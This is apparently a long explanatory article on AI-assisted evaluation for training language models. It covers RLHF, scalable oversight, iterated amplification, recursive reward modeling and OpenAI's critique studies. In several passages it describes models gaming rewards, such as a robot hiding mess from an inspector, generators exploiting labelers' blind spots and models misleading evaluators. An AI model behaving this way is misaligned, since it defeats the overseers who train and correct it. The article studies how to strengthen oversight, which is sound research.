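# AI-written critiques for human evaluators, from amplification to CriticGPT

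## Why human judgment limits training from feedback

An AI-written critique is a comment in which a language model points out a specific flaw in an answer, usually one written by another language model or a copy of the same one. The comment goes to a person who has to judge the answer and might otherwise miss the flaw. Companies such as OpenAI care about the quality of these judgments because they train their models on the results. The idea of having AI assist the judges dates from 2018 and responds to a weakness in the training method behind most chat assistants.

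### How training from human feedback works

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell a better answer from a worse one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied nearly the same procedure to general user requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

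A small programming task from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows the steps. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir".

The generator, the model in training, writes several answers to the same request. Suppose it writes two programs. Program A converts the requested path to its full form and checks whether it starts with the text "/safedir". Program B splits the path at the slashes and compares it with "/safedir" directory by directory. A is shorter and easier to read, but it opens a file it should refuse, "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", because that path also starts with "/safedir".

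Next a labeler, a person paid to judge answers, picks the better program. Judging usually takes less time and skill than writing a good answer, which is much of the method's appeal. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

People cannot score every answer that a generator produces during training, so the developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a request x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). The gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a labeler prefers one answer to the other:

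P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the comparisons.

In the last step an optimization algorithm adjusts the generator so that its answers score higher. The score carries a penalty for drifting:

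R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the generator now gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the generator's answers similar to those on which the reward model learned to predict people's choices. Developers can then sample new answers, collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Labelers in the 2022 study preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

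Some training no longer uses human judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checks, which compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. These checks have replaced the reward model in much of the training that teaches models to reason. But in one of the reviewed studies, an automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks. Open-ended writing often has no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge it.

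### When the labeler misses the flaw

Suppose the labeler tries both programs on a few ordinary paths, finds that both work, and picks A because it is tidier. That label is wrong, and training on it pushes A's score above B's. A single wrong label among tens of thousands would do little damage, but labelers who miss this security flaw once will keep missing it. The reward model then learns to favor whatever their chosen programs have in common, such as short code, clean layout, and perhaps the unsafe check itself.

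Optimization then makes things worse. Programs that resemble A earn higher scores, so the generator produces more of them, along with their holes. This requires no intent to deceive, because the algorithm raises the probability of anything that scores well. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the likely result as answers that look good to the evaluator but have systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

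Stiennon and colleagues measured a related problem. They trained a series of generators against one reward model, optimizing some lightly and others hard, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. The labelers could still see that the summaries were bad, but the reward model predicted their preferences wrongly. New comparisons can correct that kind of error, but not mistakes in the labelers' own judgment, because their choices are the only standard the reward model has.

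Stiennon and colleagues discuss an earlier summarization project in which labelers rated the model's summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon's team avoided this problem by giving labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room, an approach that depended on researchers who could recognize a good summary. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

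Hiring better judges would help for a while. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example, yet they still missed many bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought that some people could surely outdo their models. But hiring better judges improves evaluation only once, while models keep improving. Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI studies of critiques, argued in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks as AI progresses, so RLHF should start to fail at some point. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same reason for building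 a critic, noting that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for people to spot.

### Random and systematic error

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi adopt a definition from a study by Egashira and colleagues, which considers right and wrong answers separately. Within each group, errors are random if they are equally likely for every request and answer, and systematic if they depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A labeler who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, while one who does not know that Program A's check is unsafe makes a systematic error every time the check appears.

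Extra labels correct only some errors. If three labelers vote on A and B, and each independently picks the wrong program 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time, and more voters bring that figure toward zero. If the hole is so obscure that 70% of labelers pick the wrong program, the majority is wrong about 78% of the time, and more voters bring that figure toward 100%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that more labels average out independent errors centered on the right judgment, but not a persistent lean in one direction. Their hypothesis that stressful working conditions cause such a lean is still untested, but the statistics do not depend on it.

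Checking whether labelers agree does not expose the problem either. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which suggests they used fairly similar standards, but two people who overlook the same flaw also agree. Li and Cai (2026) prove a version of this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In their simplified mathematical setting, disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not any error they share.

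The clearest training experiments use automatic checkers, because there the experimenter knows the right answer. If a checker randomly accepts wrong answers at rate p and rejects right ones at rate q, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − p − q. As long as that factor is above zero, training should still improve the model, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the reward reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. This tolerance varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

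Systematic errors can do far more damage. When a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python", the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Training exploits such an error only if the model produces the trigger often enough, and gains enough from it, for the behavior to be reinforced. A version of the trigger that worked only half the time did not cause a similar drop.

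Nobody has run the same experiment on human labelers with that level of control, so the comparison is an inference. It is plausible because the known human weaknesses involve features that any generator produces from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists favoring longer answers and fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people more often prefer answers that match the user's own views.

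Random errors in the labels can also produce a systematic bias in the reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset of human preferences. The correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose with the share of labels swapped, from 0.16 with none swapped to 0.39 with half swapped. A generator could exploit this preference for length by writing longer answers.

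### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Researchers call this problem "scalable oversight", a term whose meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for training a system when thorough evaluation is possible only occasionally. In the paper's example, designers want to reward an office-cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot must learn mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot could then earn reward by hiding a mess under the rug. The paper suggests carrying out the full inspection on a small share of occasions and letting the robot learn which quick signals predict its result. The robot would then have no reason to hide the mess, because doing so breaks the link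 between a clean-looking floor and a satisfied user.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the 2016 problem, a person can reach the right verdict given enough time, just as a security engineer would find the hole in Program A in an unhurried review. More time may not be enough in the 2022 problem, because the model has knowledge or abilities that its supervisors lack, or because it is deliberately misleading them. When no available expert would find a flaw, supervisors need help from the models themselves, even though they cannot simply trust the models' answers.

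Papers often credit the newer meaning to the 2016 paper, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does. The older meaning is still in use. For example, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

Bowman and colleagues also tested sandwiching, a way to study the newer problem before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task at which a model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. They have ordinary people work on it with the model, and use experts or an answer key only at the end to check the result. In a first trial, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small,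 with 100 questions and results from four people for each of two tasks.

### Critiques as a form of help

AI can support a judge through free conversation, summaries of a long text, or a debate between two models. A critique is narrower because it identifies one flaw and its location. According to the critique of Program A in McAleese and colleagues' paper, checking how a path starts is insecure because a user could give another directory a similar name. The labeler can check this claim in a minute by creating a directory called "/safedir-old" and running the program, rather than searching the program for an unknown problem.

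Saunders and colleagues argue for critiques on the grounds that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. They also see critiques as a natural remedy for misleading answers in particular, because a critic as capable as the generator could point out flaws that people tend to miss. Critiques are thus meant to reduce systematic error. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can introduce new biases while removing some human ones, and that new consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF worse. A critic that never mentions a certain kind of bug, or keeps reporting one that is not there, could influence every labeler who uses it in the same direction.

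In October 2018, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of that model as helpers. In November 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which assistants trained from human feedback help people judge the next, more capable model. In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first sizable experiment with critiques, which used summaries of short texts. In June 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues had trained to criticize code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that by December 2025 an automatic reviewer was checking every code change proposed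 inside OpenAI, and that the software engineers working on a change read any comments it left.

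## How help with evaluation was meant to build on itself

If a model helps a person judge answers more accurately, those judgments can train a better model, which can then help with harder tasks. Both 2018 proposals rely on this loop, but the person uses the help to answer questions in iterated amplification and to judge another model's work in recursive reward modeling.

### Iterated amplification

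Christiano and colleagues wanted a training signal for tasks that no single person can do or judge well, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model that imitates people's opinions may repeat their mistakes, and waiting to see how each design works out takes about ten years. But a person can split the question into parts, such as how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. The question of cost can then be split into questions about construction costs, and those into questions about the costs of comparable projects.

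The person, H, gives the parts to copies of a model, X. H then reads the answers and decides which design is better, which involves value judgments such as how much risk is acceptable. X then learns to give the same final answer without splitting the question.

In Christiano and colleagues' version, four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and gives a final answer. The system records every step.
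2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's choices, meaning the next subquestion or the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns from these questions and final answers by ordinary supervised learning.

H′ saves human time because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns to copy the answers H can give alone. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next.

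Suppose every question splits into three, five levels deep. The final answer then depends on 3⁵ = 243 simple questions, but nobody has to work through the whole tree. At each stage H splits a question once, and X, which has already learned to answer the parts, answers them directly. Christiano and colleagues expected the finished model to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H.

### Tests on algorithmic tasks

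The paper's experiments used five artificial tasks, and a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human expert.

| Task | Question for the model | Queries to the splitting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through a list of 64 assignments? | 6,000 |
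| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

To find where an item is after 12 shuffles, the algorithm queries X for its position after six, then for where an item starting from that position ends up after six more. For 13 shuffles, it adds a query about one more shuffle. The chain of questions ends at single shuffles, for which the correct answer is supplied automatically.

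Christiano and colleagues compared this training with supervised learning from correct answers. Amplification learned the tasks with modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of queries in the table.

The experiments show that a model can keep improving by learning from its own assisted answers, without an outside score. But the paper acknowledges that they don't show whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate such messy splitting.

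### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training agents with a reward model, as in RLHF, and helping the person who gives the feedback. The user first trains an agent, A(1), on a task simple enough to judge without help. A(1) then helps the user judge the work of A(2), and in general A(k−1) helps the user judge the work of A(k). The help could be a summary, background information, an analysis of A(k)'s internal workings or the solution to a smaller problem.

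The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it directly, the user would have to read and assess every novel. Helpers could instead summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Each task covers one aspect of the book and requires far less writing than a novel. Most educated people could do these tasks, so the user can judge the helpers' work and train the helpers from feedback too.

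In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Leike described a case with more levels. An agent designs a computer chip so complicated that even an expert cannot understand the whole plan. The user knows which properties matter, such as speed and heat, and trains a helper to report on each. If the heat report is too hard to check, the user splits that job again, until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training starts with those tasks and works upward. Finally, a single reward model learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and helpers, so they do not have to examine everything the agent does.

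The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome takes less labor or fewer insights than producing the right behavior. The 2018 paper notes that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer can take as much work as answering the question. It suggests asking for an explanation too, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce. The same reasoning favors giving evaluators critiques rather than bare verdicts.

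### The analogy with "for all" statements

The paper supports its assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The analogy first appeared in the 2018 proposal for debate, a related method in which two models argue in front of a human judge.

Ordinary reward modeling resembles the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ(x) is true". The agent proposes x, and the user checks whether φ(x) holds. Some problems of this form are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. For example, known methods can take exponential time to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method exists for solving the hardest problems of this kind.

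Adding a helper gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x such that φ(x, y) is true for all y". The file-opening task from the previous section has this form, where x is a program, y is a path, and φ(x, y) means that the program handles the path correctly. A safe program must handle every path correctly, and no labeler can try them all. But if a helper suggests "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", one test is enough to show that Program A fails.

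In a 2018 online discussion of the proposal, Leike described this as a game in which A(2) proposes a plan, A(1) names its largest weakness, and the person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is. Here A(1) helps by giving a critique, but the paper discusses many other kinds of help.

Each further level of helpers adds a quantifier, and the quantifiers alternate between "there is" and "for all". Mathematicians can express practically every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

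The analogy is loose, however, because "for all y" covers every path, while a trained helper suggests only those it finds. If the helper misses the neighboring directory, the labeler approves Program A.

### Whether the two proposals differed

In the same discussion, a reader asked whether recursive reward modeling was part of Christiano's research program, since Christiano had already described applying reward modeling recursively. Leike was not entirely sure. The DeepMind team had understood amplification differently, as imitating an expert's reasoning. Leike added that a broad reading of amplification would include even the Go program AlphaGo, and that it was hard to see what such a reading would exclude.

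Christiano answered that iterated amplification is a general framework that alternates between amplification, which combines a model with other resources into a more capable system, and distillation, which trains a new model to do what that system does. Recursive reward modeling fits this framework, although Christiano understood that it was developed mostly independently. Christiano did not count debate as an instance of the framework, but expected debate and amplification to succeed or fail together.

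The versions in the two papers still differ in practice. In the imitation version, an expert shows how to reason through a question and a model copies those steps, while recursive reward modeling requires only a judgment of the result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that imitating reasoning might produce agents that are easier to understand and trust, but that they might not be economically competitive. OpenAI's critique experiments follow the judging approach.

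### The original rationale

The case for AI-assisted evaluation comes down to four claims, which together form its original rationale:

1. Checking an answer, or a critique of it, is easier than producing the answer.
2. People can therefore train assistants that make their judgments more accurate.
3. People can repeat this over many levels without errors growing.
4. Training on assisted judgments yields trustworthy models on tasks that people cannot judge alone, even where a model would otherwise learn to hide flaws.

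Each claim could fail even if the ones before it hold. Critiques may be easy to check, but a hurried labeler may accept false ones. An assistant may help people judge short programs better without helping them train a better assistant for long ones. Evaluators may become more accurate on average but miss the particular flaws that training rewards.

### Is checking really easier?

Leike defended the first claim in a December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike wrote that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Leike also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for the conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing one takes about 12 hours, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

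The conference figures are weaker evidence than they look. Most submissions fail, so two committees would often agree by chance.

Leike's essay includes counterexamples, such as that signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Food supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients on the label, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to check. Leike also warned that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who does not know this would miss it in the training code. If the code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

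These exceptions matter most for the fourth claim, which covers models that would otherwise learn to hide flaws. Although most honest work may be easier to check than to produce, the reverse may be true in the cases that worry safety researchers.

### Tasks that do not split and aspects that nobody checks

Both schemes require someone to divide a problem into parts, but some problems may not divide well. Christiano and colleagues replied that the division need not be efficient. If several copies of a model working together do even slightly better than one, training can pass the improvement on to the next model. The copies can also work one after another, which suits problems that a human team could not tackle in parallel. Human organizations outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which the copies do not have.

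That reply covers problems that split badly, but not those where splitting loses the essential information. Leike named moral philosophy as another difficult case in the Future of Life Institute interview. A person can judge whether a book on ethics is new or interesting, but Leike did not know how to judge whether it changes the reader's values in the right direction. Evaluations higher in the tree depend on reliable judgments at the bottom.

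Splitting an evaluation also risks leaving something out. If the user forgets to have a helper check one aspect of the work, A(k) can develop that aspect in any way that raises its score. For example, if the novelist's helpers cover plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks for plagiarism, a novel that copies whole chapters from a good book could score very well.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes that one agent suggest how to split the evaluation and another criticize the suggestion by naming aspects it leaves out. The user could also judge a split by its real-world results. In 2019 Leike treated the first idea as a matter for the far future and expected human experts to write down what they cared about until then. Leike also thought three to five levels might be enough for many tasks.

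### Errors passed up the levels

According to the 2018 paper, it is an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next. The answer depends on how many helper reports each judgment uses and how often one bad report makes that judgment wrong.

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 2% of judgments at every level go wrong for new reasons, such as a labeler's slip. Let a be the number of helper reports behind each judgment, multiplied by the chance that one wrong report makes the judgment wrong. As long as errors are fairly rare, the error rate at level k is roughly:

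e(k) = 2% + a × e(k−1)

With five reports per judgment, *a* is 0.5 if a wrong report spoils the judgment 10% of the time, 1 if 20%, and 1.5 if 30%.

| Level | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 8% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 26.4% |

When a is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%, however many levels there are. When a is 1.5, more than a quarter of the judgments are wrong by the fifth level. The third claim therefore holds only if people catch most of the bad reports they receive. Extra helpers can make judgments worse if people cannot tell which reports are wrong.

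*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests two ways to reduce errors: using several agents for the same job, and training agents to look for mistakes. If errors stay within bounds and each round of training works, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, with each step relying on the one before. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes similar remedies, such as having three instances of the same language model analyze a patient's symptoms independently and comparing their answers. But copies of one model are likely to share many errors that voting does not remove.

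The algorithmic experiments are somewhat encouraging. Answering a question about 12 shuffles requires two correct answers about six shuffles, so a is about 2, yet accuracy fell only slightly from one depth to the next. The model could learn an exact rule, so it presumably made few new errors to pass on. In some cases the splitting algorithm also caught errors by returning a question mark when the partial answers were inconsistent. Fewer such checks are available for judgments of novels or chip designs. In the 2019 interview, Leike said the team had not yet done much work on how errors accumulate.

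### A trial with whole books

OpenAI ran the first large trial. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books averaging more than 100,000 words, most of them fiction. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined groups of 10 to 13 summaries into new texts for the model to summarize, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. For context, the program also showed the model earlier summaries from the same level.

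Labelers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and RLHF used both to train the model. Above the lowest level, labelers evaluated each new summary without seeing the book itself, with help from the shorter summaries the model had already written, which they judged it against.

Dividing the work into steps saved a great deal of labor. A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single step. Labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 sample summaries and comparisons.

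For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model had 175 billion parameters. Over 5% of its summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, but on average they were still much worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and the model often confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

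Whole-book summaries also received significantly lower ratings than any of the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from one level of summary to the next. For example, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeler one level higher, reading that summary as the source text, would have no reason to object when the next summary repeated the error.

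Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers use the model's summaries as an aid while judging against the original book. Labelers could then have looked up confusing or contradictory passages, which might have reduced the accumulated error. The researchers chose the simpler design because their models could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and the alternative would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

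Training on the higher levels brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first step of combining them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. This supports reusing skills learned on easy tasks but counts against the idea that feedback at each new level improves the model further. More training on all levels made the largest model noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues suspected several causes, including poor summaries from lower levels, which made labelers agree less often, but could not rule out a programming error.

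The trial was also easier than the problem the 2018 proposals were meant to solve. People can evaluate a book summary by reading the book, though this takes a long time. The experiment therefore addressed scalable oversight in its older sense, where the problem is how long evaluation takes, and not tasks beyond human ability. Because a fixed program divided the task, the experiment also did not test whether people or models can find good ways to divide one.

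### Assisted evaluation in OpenAI's 2022 plan

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* set out a three-part plan for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI would train models from human feedback, train models to help people evaluate, and eventually train models to do alignment research. The second part was necessary because models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

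OpenAI named recursive reward modeling as its main direction and listed four projects. One was the book summarizer, whose chapter summaries could help people judge summaries of whole books. The second was a model that browsed the web for quotes and links so people could check facts. The third was a model that wrote critiques of its own answers. OpenAI was also preparing a set of programming tasks that people would find very hard to evaluate without help.

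The plan depended less on the third claim than the 2018 proposals had. OpenAI aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would check the results. It knew of no solution to alignment that would work indefinitely and was not trying to find one. In an essay that December, Leike conceded that recursive reward modeling would not scale forever, but argued that it only had to scale far enough to supervise much of this research. There is then less need to keep adding levels, but the first claim matters more, because the plan works only if people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it.

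OpenAI also warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. It added that the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if it is not properly aligned.

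## Learning to critique from human examples: the 2022 study

The self-critiquing model in OpenAI's plan came from the study by Saunders and colleagues. They used a modest task called topic-based summarization, in which a model summarizes one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or a person's family. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 of these texts, choosing topics that a keyword search could not cover. They usually added one topic that the text did not mention, for which the right response was that there is no answer.

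### One model for several linked tasks

In one of the stories, the narrator admires a quiet king who never seems to give orders and does the work himself. The last words reveal that the king is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarize the story's setting. The table shows how the tasks build on one another.

| Task | What the model receives besides the text and question | Output in the example |
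|---|---|---|
| Answer | Nothing | A summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
| Say whether the answer is flawed | The answer | Yes |
| Critique | The answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Judge the critique | The answer and the critique | Yes, it is valid and helpful |
| Refine | The answer and the critique | The same summary, now set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |

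The critique deals with a single flaw because labelers were told to raise one issue per critique. They were also told to avoid vague complaints that an answer could be better. The critique doesn't mention that the summary also spends two sentences on the king's character and the narrator's thoughts, which have little to do with the setting, and the refined version keeps both.

Saunders and colleagues collected the examples in three rounds because most of the tasks require a model's output. In the first round, labelers wrote questions about a text and answered them, and the researchers trained a model on the results. In the second round, labelers read several of that model's answers to each question, rated each from 1 to 7, and listed its flaws, starting with the worst. They graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as serious as the one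 below. They often also rewrote the answer to fix the flaws one at a time.

The yes-or-no verdicts also came from these critiques. An answer counted as flawless if the labeler wrote no critique of it, and labelers had to write at least one whenever they rated an answer below 7. In the third round, a model trained on the earlier examples wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer. Labelers marked the helpful ones and could add their own if they had a better one.

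After each round, the researchers trained a model on all the data collected so far. For topic-based summaries, the final training set held about 6,200 answers, 31,300 verdicts on answers, 15,300 critiques, 41,700 judgments of critiques and 14,300 refinements. The model learned these tasks by imitating the labelers, without a reward model. On critique examples, for instance, the researchers trained it to predict only the labeler's critique, not the text and answer that came before it.

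### Why the critic and the generator were the same model

Saunders and colleagues used one model for every task, so they expected the critic to "know about" any mistake that the generator knew about. A weaker separate critic might have missed mistakes that the generator could recognize. The study separately tested whether the model could put the mistakes it knew about into words, which using one model does not guarantee.

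Joint training also gave the model a way to rate its own critiques. Asked whether a critique is helpful, the model assigns some probability to the word "Yes" and some to "No". The helpfulness score is:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers needed such a filter because they always made the model produce a critique, even if the answer had no flaw.

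The filter was useful but unreliable, as a random sample from the paper shows. A summary of Noël Oakeshott's family mentioned four children but did not name them. A critique that the summary should include their names scored 0.95, and a labeler agreed that it was helpful. Another critique, that the summary left out her father's opposition to her marriage, scored 0.83, but the labeler rejected it.

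### The assistance experiment

The main experiment tested whether these critiques help people find flaws. Labelers received a text, a question and a summary, and wrote as many different critiques of the summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques of each summary from the researchers' best model. The researchers changed the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, to get varied critiques.

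The labelers saw a list of critiques with duplicates removed, sorted from most to least helpful by score, with the scores shown. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it. The researchers used texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than any in the training data for this task, because they expected the help to matter more for longer texts.

Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a single labeler wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labelers reviewed each type of summary with and without help, which made six conditions. Six labelers worked on each question, one per condition, and none of them had seen the text before. They had no time limit. They were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, but to take enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of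 the time.

Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. For summaries written by the model, help raised the share in which labelers found at least one flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9. If the additional flaws were real, a reward model trained on the unassisted judgments would have learned to treat many flawed summaries as perfect.

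Most of the critiques in the assisted group came from the model, and labelers edited only 15.3% of those they used. An assisted labeler adopted about as many model critiques as an unassisted labeler found in total. Since the total rose by only half, assisted labelers must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own as the unassisted group did. The model may have already written the critiques they would have made, or they may have searched less hard because they had help.

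One of the paper's random samples shows how the second possibility could do harm. In the story, the narrator finds a coworker dead beside a golf cart. In the model's summary, the narrator walks to the cart. The unassisted labeler objected that the narrator runs there, called this a major error, and rated the summary 4. The assisted labeler used a model critique about unnecessary information, recorded no other flaw, and rated it 6. Two labelers can differ for many reasons, so this case proves little, but losses like this one can occur even when assistance helps on average.

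Finding the extra flaws took little extra time. In an earlier trial, unassisted labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes. Labelers who saw four critiques found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and those who saw eight found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes. In the main experiment, assisted labelers were slightly slower, but only because they wrote more critiques, each of which added about a minute.

Saunders and colleagues also tried supporting each critique with quotations from the text or the summary. The quotations saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest stretch of words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

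### Mostly minor flaws

Evaluators who had help from AI-written critiques found more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones. Among the types of flaw, omissions increased the most, and factual errors increased by less. Omissions are a weak measure of quality because every summary leaves something out.

Another random sample used a text about asynchronous programming, which lets one program switch between several tasks. The unassisted labeler gave the model's summary a perfect 7. The assisted labeler gave it a 5 and listed three omissions, including the name of the component that schedules the tasks. It is hard to say which labeler was right without a rule for how much detail a summary needs. Training on the stricter ratings might mainly teach the generator to write longer summaries.

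Saunders and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and note that some of the critiques found with help were nitpicks. They add that on subjective tasks, where labelers want different things, there may be no answer that satisfies everyone. A critic could still be useful there, because each labeler could pick out the complaints they care about without finding them all themselves.

### A check with planted flaws

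The extra critiques might also have been false. A labeler who sees eight confidently worded critiques may accept one that is wrong, and in the main experiment that mistake would count as a flaw found. The labelers' reports don't distinguish a correct critique of a bad summary from a misleading critique of a good one.

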